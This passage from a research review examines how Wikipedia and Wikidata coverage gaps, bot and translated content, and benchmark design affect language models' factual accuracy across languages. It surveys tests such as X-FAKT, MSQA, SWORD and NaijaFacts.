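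Only 106 of the 150 concepts in Chen's data (71%) had a usable Swahili article, meaning one that was more than a stub, while every other edition had at least 89%. Chen also flagged articles that an editor had made with Wikipedia's translation tool, that an account with a name ending in "bot" had created, or whose recent edits came mostly from such accounts. This applied to 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with 15% in Hindi and no more than 7% in most European editions. That leaves 62 of the 150 concepts (41%) with a usable Swahili article that was not flagged.

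A flagged article may still be good, because a fluent editor may have corrected the translation. The true share of machine-made text could also be higher, since the check can't detect text translated elsewhere and pasted in. For religion, the topic on which editions differed most, Swahili was near the middle of the 20 languages. Removing the flagged articles in all the languages checked lowered the average distance for religion only from 0.034 to 0.032, so bots and translation explain little of the difference in framing.

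### Wrong names in Wikidata

Other languages besides Inuktitut also have copied English labels in Wikidata. When Lignos and colleagues examined the database in 2022, it had only 539 labels in Tigrinya, a language of more than 9 million people in the Horn of Africa. Half of them, including 245 of the 281 people's names, were in the Latin alphabet instead of the Ge'ez script that Tigrinya uses. A native speaker confirmed that only the names in Ge'ez should count as Tigrinya. Asturian, spoken by at most 450,000 people in Spain, had more than 5 million labels, the fourth-largest number of any language, and 97% were identical to the English ones. Many of these are probably correct, because Spanish labels matched English 93.5% of the time. But Asturian speakers are unlikely to have checked millions of names, and Lignos and colleagues suspect automated copying.

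These figures are more than four years old, and editors may have corrected many of the labels since then. The later audit by Conia and colleagues doesn't show whether they have, because it mostly examined languages with good coverage.

Lignos and colleagues also tested WikiAnn, a collection of Wikipedia text in which a program had marked the names of people, places and organizations. They added it to training data that human annotators had marked in seven African languages. The resulting models were slightly worse at finding names in Amharic and Igbo, and showed no clear change in the other five languages.

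### Faithful answers from bad sources

A model that repeats a wrong date from its only source is making an honest mistake, as explained earlier. Giving the model that source again when it answers wouldn't correct the error. The model would cite a real passage that contains the wrong date, and the answer would pass a check on whether the passage supports it.

Bots and translation could also make a model too confident. If a bot writes the same error into a thousand articles, the repetition may make a model more confident in it. If someone translates an English error into Swahili, a model trained on both versions may treat them as independent sources. In both cases the edition grows, and the model may become more confident without becoming more accurate. This is an inference, since neither Chen nor Tatariya and colleagues measured confidence. If it is correct, adding articles could leave a model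 worse calibrated than if it had seen nothing on the subject and been less certain of its answer.

Contradictions between editions are another problem. Chen cites an experiment in which the same model credited Popov with inventing radio when answering in Russian, and Marconi when answering in English and Italian. Each answer may reflect what people write in that language. But if the model has learned both accounts, there is reason to mention the dispute, and leaving it out makes either answer seem more certain than the evidence supports.

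Small editions can still be useful for training despite these problems. Tatariya and colleagues note that Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text for many languages. When they trained XLM-R further on raw Wikipedia text, its topic scores rose in 27 of 29 languages, although some of the gains were tiny. The Yorùbá score rose from 0.56 to 0.63 with the raw edition, which had thousands of one-word articles, and to 0.66 with the cleaned one. Lignos and colleagues urge researchers to clean up Wikidata with the help of speakers instead of avoiding it.

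Much of an edition's reliability depends on whether it has speakers to maintain it. The Language Committee decided to move what remained of the Greenlandic edition to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions until they are ready. According to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026), an edition in Nawat, a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, spent 16 years in the Incubator, much of that time dormant, until a group organized the community and trained contributors. Wikimedia recognized it as a full edition in January 2026.

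A developer could also use a small edition mainly to teach a model the language and check its facts against Wikidata or a larger edition. That would catch some errors about chemistry or world history, but few about a local town that only the small edition describes.

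## Tests that put the same facts to models in several languages

An encyclopedia's gaps and errors matter to chatbot users only if they change the chatbot's answers. Researchers look for such changes by testing a model on the same facts in several languages and comparing the results. They do this in four main ways, and the size of the difference they find between languages depends heavily on the method.

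### Four ways to ask about one fact

A researcher can test in several ways whether a model has learned that Douglas Adams was born in Cambridge. She can give it the unfinished sentence "Douglas Adams was born in" and see how the model completes it. She can ask where he was born and mark the short answer. She can state that he was born in Cambridge and ask whether that is true. Or she can ask for a biography and check every claim in it.

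The oldest of these designs asks a model to complete a statement. LAMA, an English test from 2019, led to the multilingual X-FACTR in 2020 and mLAMA in 2021. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) used this design to test nine open models on 1,742 facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. They counted a reply as correct if it began with the expected answer. They also tested the models with the subject of each fact placed in a short story. For example, a test could describe Alex arriving in Germany and heading for the capital, then ask the model to name the city. Recall was generally lower with the stories in all five languages, so direct tests probably overstate how often a model would use a fact correctly in conversation.

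*PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) turned Wikidata statements into multiple-choice questions with four options in 12 languages. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, got 54.2% right in nine high-resource languages and 42.3% in Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili. Random guessing would get 25% right. If Qwen guessed at random whenever it hadn't learned the answer, it had learned about 39% of the answers in the first group and 23% in the second, a larger relative gap than the raw scores suggest.

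The same model shows quite different gaps on other tests. Von Rad and colleagues also ran it on BMLAMA, which descends from mLAMA, where it scored 26.5% and 24.7% in the two groups of languages. On Global-MMLU, a set of translated exam questions, it scored 68.6% and 50.1%. The gap is about 2, 12 or 18 points, depending on the test. These tests differ in subject matter as well as design, so no single figure represents a model's language gap.

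True-or-false tests are easy to mark, but a model can get half the answers right by guessing, and a tendency to favour one answer can distort the results. Long answers are closest to what chatbots write, but they are the hardest to mark. A method called FActScore splits a text into single claims and checks each one against a source. In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) extended it to biographies in 19 languages, with Wikipedia as the source. They found that hallucination rates varied by language, especially between high- and low-resource languages.

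### Short answers about countries

*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, February 2025) introduced a test called X-FAKT. It has about 800 different facts, each in 13 languages, though the paper describes it as 10,000 facts in 13 languages. Every question asks which country a person or thing, such as a politician, a city or a festival, belongs to. The answer is always one of 13 countries, each paired with one of the languages, as Nepal is with Nepali.

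All 14 models did better when the correct answer was the country paired with the language of the question. Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model and the best of the group, was wrong on 2.4% of these questions and 9.9% of the others. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 10% and 46%. For example, several models answered correctly in Arabic that the artist Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, but not in English or Swahili.

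Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models store many facts separately in each language. A model might instead guess the language's home country when it lacks the answer. If it answered "Nepal" to every question in Nepali, it would correctly answer every question whose answer is Nepal and miss all the others, without storing any facts about Nepal. The error rates for the two groups of questions can't distinguish such guessing from stored local facts.

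But the habit can't explain the difference between high-resource and low-resource languages, because it would lower the error rate on home questions and raise it on the others. Both rates were higher in the low-resource languages. Averaged over all the models, the error rate on home questions was 3.8% in high-resource languages and 29.5% in low-resource ones, and the rate on the other questions was 29.8% in high-resource languages and 53.9% in low-resource ones.

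Some of these errors have little to do with whether the model knows the fact. Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but in Hindi it mistook the name for part of "Rio de Janeiro" and answered Brazil. Models did fairly well in Swahili and Turkish, and Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to the languages' use of the Latin alphabet. A French or American name can keep its spelling in a Swahili question but has to be written in another script in a Hindi one.

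### FactNet's 2,000 facts

Shen and colleagues ran a short-answer test on facts from FactNet, their collection of Wikidata statements matched to Wikipedia. They chose 2,000 facts, divided equally among dates, relationships, quantities and places, and spread across FactNet's three tiers of languages. They asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, about each fact without giving them any documents. The error rates in the table exclude questions the model declined to answer.

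| Model | Wrong, top tier | Wrong, middle tier | Wrong, lowest tier | Declined, top tier | Declined, lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% | 1.9% | 3.2% |

GPT-4o's error rate almost doubled from the top tier to the lowest, but it declined only slightly more questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get about 219 wrong and decline 21 in the top tier, compared with about 426 wrong and 35 declined in the lowest. It may have expressed doubt in some of its wrong answers, which these figures don't measure.

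It is unclear what the tiers measure. In the main text, the researchers call the top tier "English", which suggests that they asked the questions in different languages. But in the appendix, they describe building the questions from English property labels and the subject's title, and give only an English example. If all the questions were in English, the tiers sort the facts, not the languages of the questions. The result would then mean that GPT-4o knows less about subjects from thinly covered parts of Wikipedia, whatever language the question is in. It would not show how much accuracy the model loses when someone asks in Yorùbá.

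Error rates also depend on the kind of fact. Among the questions the paper labels English, GPT-4o was wrong on 34.2% of those about dates and periods but only 12.8% of those about locations. A test of mostly "which country" questions, like X-FAKT, will therefore make models look more reliable than a test of birth dates.

### Questions written in each language

Several newer tests are based on local knowledge. *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025) introduced GeoFact-X, which has about 600 questions for each of five countries (the United States, India, Japan, Kenya and Thailand), with the same questions in English, Hindi, Japanese, Swahili and Thai. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) covers only Korean culture and ranks models very differently from tests centred on English.

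*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of this kind. The researchers had native speakers write 1,064 questions in 11 languages and asked 21 models each question five times. The table shows the overall results for four of these models in July 2026.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% |
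| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% |

MSQA's score for each language is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. A model can therefore score low by answering wrongly or by declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese, where its predecessor had scored 43.9, a result Chen and colleagues call a collapse.

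The figures suggest that Opus 4.7 declined most of the Chinese questions. Over all 11 languages, it was right on 64.5% of the questions it attempted. If the same was true in Chinese, a score of 11.3 means it attempted only about a tenth of the questions. Applying this assumption to every language gives an overall non-committal share of about 39%, almost exactly the reported share. If so, Opus 4.7 made few false claims in Chinese, but it also failed to give answers that the older version could give. GPT-5.5 had a different fault, declining almost no questions and getting 43% of the questions wrong.

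MSQA scores are hard to compare across languages because each language has its own questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.0 in Thai and 52.8 in Japanese, although Japanese has far more text online. Chen and colleagues say the Thai questions are easier on average and the Japanese ones harder. The test is better for comparing models within one language. It also leaves out Hindi and all African languages, including Swahili, so it provides little evidence about languages with the least Wikipedia coverage.

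*DeepSEA* (October 2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, provides newer results. On question answering, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 73.8 in English, 68.1 in high-resource languages and 65.8 in low-resource ones. Gemini-3.7-Flash, the strongest model, fell from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in low-resource languages. The leading models lost much less than the open ones did. DeepSEA mixes several kinds of task, so its gaps are not directly comparable with those for recalled facts. They do suggest that results for small open models from 2024 overstate the gap in today's best systems.

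### True statements, false statements and the habit of saying "true"

*SWORD* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both true and false statements, because a model that agrees with everything would get full marks on a test with only true ones. The statements were in eight languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese.

They began with 788 million Wikidata triples (a subject, a property and a value) and kept only those with a label for all three parts in all eight languages. That left 2.1 million, or 0.27%, from which they drew 500 at random. They made four false versions of each. One replaced the subject with a random item, as in "Mount Fuji was born in Cambridge", and another replaced the value the same way. The other two used more plausible replacements, such as another city in place of Cambridge. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote out every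 triple as a sentence in each language, and the models had to label each sentence true, false or unsure.

The table compares results in English and Korean on the false statements with a random subject. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo date from 2024, and the other two models are from 2025. The figures for Qwen3-14B leave out "unsure" answers, which that model gave more often than Llama and Mistral did.

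| Model | Language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 80.1% | 69.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 88.4% | 24.8% | 56.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | English | 79.2% | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | Korean | 76.0% | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 75.4% | 81.0% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Korean | 67.2% | 78.4% | 72.8% |
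| Qwen3-14B | English | 71.8% | 85.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Korean | 27.4% | 94.2% | 60.8% |

Llama correctly accepted more of the true statements in Korean than in English, but it also accepted three-quarters of the false Korean statements. Most of its correct answers on the true Korean statements therefore came from a tendency to answer "true" regardless of the facts.

We can estimate how much of the drop in rejected falsehoods comes from this habit. The average of the two percentages measures how well the model tells true statements from false ones. A model that ignored the content would average 50% whatever its habit. For example, always answering "true" would score 100% on true statements and 0% on false ones. Half the difference between the two percentages measures how strongly the model leans towards "true". For Llama, the average falls from 74.8% in English to 56.6% in Korean, and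 the lean rises from 5.3 to 31.8 percentage points.

The share of falsehoods Llama rejects is the average minus the lean, which gives 69.5% for English and 24.8% for Korean. Of this 44.7-point drop, 26.5 points (about three-fifths) come from a stronger lean toward saying "true" in Korean. The other 18.2 points come from a weaker ability to tell true from false, which in Korean is not far above guessing.

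Qwen3-14B erred in the opposite direction. It rejected 94% of the false Korean statements, more than in English, but it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the true ones. Its average fell by 17.8 points, about as much as Llama's, even though the results on false statements alone would suggest that Korean hurt Llama badly and helped Qwen. Gemini's average fell by only 5.4 points, but it had an advantage because it had written the sentences.

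In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (November 2026), Llama 3.1 8B judged claims using supplied evidence and was 80.0% accurate in English and 17.9% accurate in Romanian. Nearly all the claims were false, so accuracy mostly measures how often the model rejects claims. Some of the 62-point gap may therefore come from a greater tendency to reject claims in English, regardless of the evidence. Measuring that tendency would require a good number of true claims in each language.

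Every fact in SWORD has a Wikidata label in all eight languages, so missing labels can't explain Llama's trouble with Korean, though there may still be much less text about these subjects in Korean. The results also don't simply follow the size of Wikipedia. The German edition is larger than the Spanish one, but Llama averaged 65.6% in German and 71.7% in Spanish. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean or Japanese. But Park and colleagues point out that Mistral Nemo is advertised as supporting both and still does worse in them, so a lack of official support is not the whole explanation.

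Another result suggests that these models often judge a statement by how familiar it seems. In 59 of 80 comparisons, they rejected plausible falsehoods at least as often as nonsensical ones. If they were checking the facts, nonsense such as "Mount Fuji was born in Cambridge" should be the easiest to reject.

### Two studies of hallucination that seem to disagree

Two studies used Wikipedia articles to look for hallucinations and reached apparently opposite conclusions about small languages. The earlier one, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), examined long answers in 30 languages. The researchers chose articles from each language's Wikipedia, had GPT-4 write two questions about each, and put the resulting 51,133 questions to 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, without showing them the articles. A detector program then compared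 each answer with the article and marked the words that seemed false or unsupported.

The detector makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected its counts. Suppose it marks 100 words in a 1,000-word text, but only 60% of the marked words are hallucinated, and it finds only 75% of all hallucinated words. The corrected estimate is 100 × 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 hallucinated words, or 8% of the text. (The actual calculation uses tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.) Dividing by the length of the text matters because the models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, and longer answers contain more errors even at the same rate.

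After this adjustment, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between a language's rate and its share of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, or its number of Wikipedia articles. Sindhi, which had only 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.8%.

The later study gave the opposite impression. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) tested five open models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic, using their MultiWikiQHalluA dataset. The table gives the share of answers in which their detector found at least one hallucinated token.

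| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Every model did worst in Icelandic in Thoresen and Smart's test, which gave models the article and asked questions whose answers appeared in it word for word. The test measured faithfulness, which means sticking to a supplied text, while Obaid ul Islam and colleagues measured what models could recall. Both results can be right, because a model may read Icelandic badly and still recall facts about Iceland that it learned in English.

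Both also depend on detectors that may be less accurate in small languages. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues trained theirs on machine-translated examples, and people had marked hallucinations in only five of the 30 languages. For the other 25, the correction relies on errors that GPT-4 inserted. The two methods' estimates had a correlation of 0.83 in the five languages where they could be compared, but all five were high-resource languages. If the correction is off by a different amount in each of the others, it could hide a real correlation with Wikipedia's size.

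Thoresen and Smart's detector labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and German, but they give no such figure for Icelandic. They warn that it may raise more false alarms in low-resource languages. Models also tend to split words in those languages into more tokens, which gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm, so even a perfectly faithful answer could look worse in Icelandic. But false alarms should affect all the models, and the Icelandic rate falls from 60% with the smallest model to 18% with a better one, so a good part of the smallest model's rate must come from real errors.

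### How the choice of questions hides missing articles

In the study by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, every question came from a Wikipedia article in the same language as the question. The article had to have at least 2,000 characters and a minimum score for collaborative editing. A subject that Sindhi Wikipedia doesn't cover, or covers in two sentences, could not produce a Sindhi question. The study therefore compared languages using only the well-covered subjects in each Wikipedia.

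Testing models only on subjects that have Wikipedia articles could hide a large difference between languages. As an invented example, suppose people ask about the same 100 subjects in two languages, and Wikipedia covers 90 of them in the larger language and 20 in the smaller. If a model is wrong 10% of the time about subjects with an article in the language of the question and 40% of the time about the rest, its error rate is 13% in the larger language and 34% in the smaller. Researchers who took questions only from existing articles would measure 10% in both, and would correctly find no correlation between error rate and the size of the encyclopedia for those questions.

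The finding on Sindhi therefore can't rule out that missing articles do harm, but it doesn't show that they do, because the 40% in the example is an assumption. The selection could also make a small language look worse. If its articles are mostly about local towns not covered in other languages, the questions will be harder than average. The detector may also mark a model's correct statement as unsupported because the article leaves out that fact.

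Tests that ask the same questions in every language leave out thinly covered facts because everything they mention needs a name in every language. SWORD lost more than 99% of its triples to this requirement, even though all eight of its languages have large Wikipedias. Adding Swahili would shrink the test further, since only about one in twenty people in Wikidata has a Swahili label. The facts that remain tend to be about famous people and places, and models do best on these in every language. So these tests probably understate the gap a Swahili speaker would notice when asking about local matters.

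Tests written by native speakers avoid part of this problem. MSQA's writers used dictionaries, government sites and local forums as well as Wikipedia. When Chen and colleagues checked the 913 questions in languages other than English, they found direct evidence in English for only 43. Such questions are more likely to reveal facts a model hasn't learned. But unless someone also translates them, they can't show whether the model would have done better on the same fact in another language.

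### Translation, automatic judges and the answer key

Translation errors can make a model seem to know less in one language than in another, because it may get a garbled question wrong even when it knows the fact. Aggarwal and colleagues used Google Translate and then checked the results by hand, with help from ChatGPT. *MuBench* (2025) used an automated system with quality checks to translate English tests into 61 languages. Even a perfect translation keeps the original choice of subjects, so a test translated from English into Thai still contains the questions that an English speaker thought worth asking.

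*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested how translation quality affects AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of recalling facts. It used two different models to translate the same tasks into ten languages. Both agents tested did worse on the weaker translations, and by similar amounts, so the difference between them stayed about the same. If this holds for factual questions, poor translation exaggerates the gap between languages but has less effect on a comparison of two models in one language.

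Marking the answers is also difficult. Exact string matching may reject a correct answer because a word's ending has changed. Moscow is *Moskva* in Russian, for example, but "in Moscow" is *v Moskve*. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the judge, but what that model learned in training can distort its marking. When Aggarwal and colleagues told a model to assume that Catherine the Great lived in India, it correctly answered "India", but Llama-3-70B, which they were trying out as the judge, objected that she had lived in Russia. In MSQA, the judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also came first in the test. It only had to check whether a reply contained the expected answer, which reduces the risk of bias towards its own answers but doesn't remove it.

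A judge's marks are less reliable in languages it handles poorly. *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026) evaluated answers in Armenian and Burmese with human checks and automatic measures of whether one text implies another and how similar the two are in meaning. Human checks matter here because "born in 1952" and "born in 1953" are very similar sentences, but only one can be right. A second test in the same language could also expose a bad translation or a bad judge, but often there isn't one. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 36% of the languages appeared in only one dataset.

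Errors in Wikidata can lose a model points for correct answers, but they can also earn it points for wrong ones, because models learn from Wikidata too. If Wikidata and the model have the same wrong birth year for somebody, the test counts the model's answer as correct, so it rewards agreement with Wikidata rather than factuality.

Wrong names in a test's answer key can by themselves create a gap between a model's scores in different languages. Conia and colleagues found error rates in Wikidata's names of about 10% in English and 32% in Chinese. If a test accepted only those names, a model that knew every correct name would score about 90% in English and 68% in Chinese, and the answer key would account for the entire 22-point gap.

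Wikidata lacks many true facts, and this causes errors too, because Park and colleagues counted an altered statement as false if Wikidata didn't contain it. This hardly matters for absurd statements, such as one that gives Mount Fuji a birthplace, but a few of the plausible ones may be true.

Researchers can reduce these problems but not eliminate them. Von Rad and colleagues began with 100,113 candidate facts and kept 58,807 after checking the answers against the web and Wikidata, removing questions that gave away the answer, and balancing the set. They also removed items from their other tests that overlapped with the facts they used for further training, but this doesn't undo what the models had already learned in pretraining. In FactNet's own fact-checking test, half of the true claims rest entirely on sentences from Wikipedia articles, and the rest draw at least partly on infoboxes or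 tables, some of which may simply repeat Wikidata.

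## Experiments that separate language from missing knowledge

A model that gives a wrong figure for Nigeria's fertility rate in Yorùbá may have misread the question or never learned the figure. Asking the same question in English helps to tell these apart. The language effect is the accuracy a model loses when only the language of the question changes, and the knowledge effect is the accuracy it loses because it lacks the fact in every language. But a question that a model gets wrong in English may be hard for other reasons, so measuring the knowledge effect also requires a comparison with similar facts that the model is more likely to have learned.

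### The same statistics for three countries

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by also asking about other countries. Native speakers and statisticians at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin (a creole based on English), and translated them into English. The researchers then asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, substituting a close equivalent where a question didn't apply. Eight models answered all 1,500 combinations of question, language and country, and Claude Opus 5, one of the eight, compared each answer with the official one. The table gives the average accuracy.

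| Country in the question | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| UK | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| US | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

In English, the models correctly answered about half the questions on the UK and the US but only a fifth of those on Nigeria. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points on Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on the other two countries. These figures measure factuality, not honesty. The models were instructed to reply with only the answer, and the judge counted a refusal as an error, so replying "I don't know" could not improve a model's score.

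### Points lost and shares lost

Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by the most points on questions about the UK and the US because the models knew more about those countries. On Nigeria, the models answered about 20 of every 100 questions correctly in English, so even a complete failure in Yorùbá would have lowered their score by only about 20 points, compared with 50 on the US. The share of correct English answers lost was nearly the same for every country: 44% on Nigeria, 44% on the UK and 47% on the US.

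Afolabi and colleagues describe the 30-point gap between countries as more than three times the largest language effect on the Nigerian questions. This compares the country gap at its widest, in English, with the language gap at its narrowest, on Nigerian questions. On the US questions, scores are 24 points lower in Yorùbá than in English, and among the Yorùbá questions the country gap is only 16 points. Correct answers fall by about 60% when the questions switch from the UK or US to Nigeria and by about 45% when they switch from English to Yorùbá, so the knowledge effect is still larger, but not three times as large.

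For the strongest models, the country a question is about matters much more than the language it is asked in. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answered UK and US questions almost as well in the four Nigerian languages as in English, with changes of −6 to +3 points. But Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, which scored 66% to 79% on UK and US questions in English, scored only 28% or 29% on questions about Nigeria. Language had a larger effect on Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3, which lost 28 to 32 points on UK and US questions in the Nigerian languages, or about two-thirds of their English scores.

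Models in the grid also show no sign of answering better about Nigeria in a Nigerian language. If the two losses simply multiplied, models would score about 10.6% on Yorùbá questions about Nigeria, and they actually score 11.2%. These questions already name the country, so the result fits the suspicion that models in the test by Aggarwal and colleagues were partly guessing the language's home country.

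### Article counts, Pidgin and two adapted models

For all three countries, accuracy is highest in English, followed by Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Apart from Pidgin, this is also the order of the languages by number of Wikipedia articles. Pidgin has the smallest edition of the five, with about 1,600 articles, but accuracy drops least from English to Pidgin, presumably because a model trained on English can process much of it. Models may therefore be accurate in a language with a very small Wikipedia if it resembles a language with a very large one.

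The rest of the trend is weak evidence about Wikipedia's effect. English was likely to come first anyway, and the other three languages have only six possible orders, so they would match the article counts by chance one time in six. Hausa also has much more general web text than Yorùbá, which could explain their order equally well.

The results for each model on the Nigerian questions show how uneven the language effect is.

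| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 26% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Grok 4.6 | 29% | 23% | 25% | 25% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15% | 17% | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 18% | 16% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 3 (675B) | 17% | 14% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| N-ATLaS (8B) | 15% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| AfroLlama-V1 (8B) | 11% | 7% | 6% | 0% | 5% |

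With 100 questions per cell, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so GPT-5.6's higher scores in Hausa and Igbo than in English could easily be due to chance. Averaging over eight models removes only some of this noise, because every model answered the same 100 questions.

The last two models are versions of Llama 3, a small open model, with further training on African languages. AfroLlama-V1 had no extra training in Igbo and scored 0% in it. N-ATLaS had about 200,000 Igbo training examples, as many as for Hausa or Yorùbá, but scored 6% in Igbo and 12% in Hausa. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that adapting a small model to a language neither supplies the facts nor makes the model robust to a change of language.

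They are probably right about the facts, since both models scored low even in English. Their second conclusion is harder to support, because they didn't test Llama 3 without the extra training. N-ATLaS beat Mistral Large 3, a model more than 80 times its size, in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, but scored slightly lower in English. The differences are only a few points each, but they suggest the extra training may have helped the model read the questions.

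### Whether a wrong answer means the fact is missing

To test whether the models had learned the answers but couldn't write them in the Nigerian languages, Afolabi and colleagues asked the Nigerian questions again in those languages but requested answers in English. Accuracy hardly changed, with differences from −0.9 points in Hausa to +1.9 in Yorùbá. They infer that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá has not learned it.

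This rules out most trouble expressing the answer, but the models still had to understand a question in Yorùbá. In the grid of results, the average was 11% with question and answer in Yorùbá, about 13% with only the question in Yorùbá, and 20% with both in English. Most of the 9-point drop must happen while the model reads the question or looks for the answer. Repeating the test on the UK and US questions would be more informative, because the models had far more correct answers to recover there.

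Even when a model fails to answer a question in English, it may still have stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts it stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the text leading up to each fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply the missing name or date, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed at the end of the text. They then asked about the fact without the text, in two wordings and in both directions (where did Oasis first play, and which band first played there).

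GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall roughly a quarter to a third of those without reasoning first. In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Direct recall was worse for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth, but without reasoning it recalled only 63% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 85% from the most-viewed.

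Some of what looks like missing knowledge about Nigeria may therefore be failed recall. The share is hard to estimate because Calderon and colleagues used facts from Wikipedia's running text, while most of the Nigerian figures come from tables in an official report. The grid's knowledge effect is best treated as an upper limit on how much the models never learned.

Random variation could also account for part of the language effect. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that models can often produce the right answer in a second language but answer less consistently there. Combining several answers to the same question raised the models' transfer scores by up to 12 points. The Nigerian experiment used one answer per question, so it can't distinguish a model that never gets a fact right in Yorùbá from one that gets it right a third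 of the time.

### Eighty-one questions from one survey

The Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024 supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers. A model that hadn't learned the contents of that report would probably get most of those 81 wrong. The test therefore contains far fewer than 100 independent facts, and the true uncertainty is larger than the 4-point standard error.

The evidence of a Nigerian deficit comes mostly from this one survey. Across all languages, the models answered 8.6% of the survey questions correctly. They averaged 15.4% on all the Nigerian questions, so they must have averaged about 44% on the 19 that didn't come from the survey. That is above their 38% average on the full UK and US sets, but the comparison isn't fair. Eleven of the Nigerian questions asked about the statistical system (what an abbreviation stands for, for example) rather than for a figure, and the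 UK and US versions of those questions may have been just as easy.

The survey's final report is also recent, published in 2025 after the release of AfroLlama-V1. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the age of the figures isn't the problem, because models did no better on the 2006 census, with 9.2% correct. But only three questions concern that census.

The UK and US questions may have been easier for other reasons. Several are about access to water and sanitation, where a model can guess a figure near 100% for a rich country and often be right. The researchers also infer that prominence can't explain the Nigerian deficit, because the models score almost the same on the UK as on the US, which has a much greater online presence. But both countries are extremely well documented, so the amount of text may barely affect the gap between their scores even if a lack of text greatly lowers Nigeria's.

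The researchers answered some of these objections with a larger test. They wrote English question sets for all 54 African countries, with 118 to 125 questions per country, and gave them to Claude Opus 5. Programs fetched the statistics directly from the World Bank and the organization behind the health surveys. The model correctly answered 96% of the culture questions, 98% of the politics questions and 26% of the 5,358 statistics questions. The weakness on statistics is therefore not limited to Nigeria or to one report. But the culture and politics questions covered capitals, leaders and landmarks, which are among the best-known facts about a country, and the test had no matching UK or US set.

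Afolabi and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that models miss these figures because they are in tables inside PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. If they are right, models may learn even a public, official fact only when someone writes it in a sentence, as an encyclopedia article might.

### Exam questions in 91 languages

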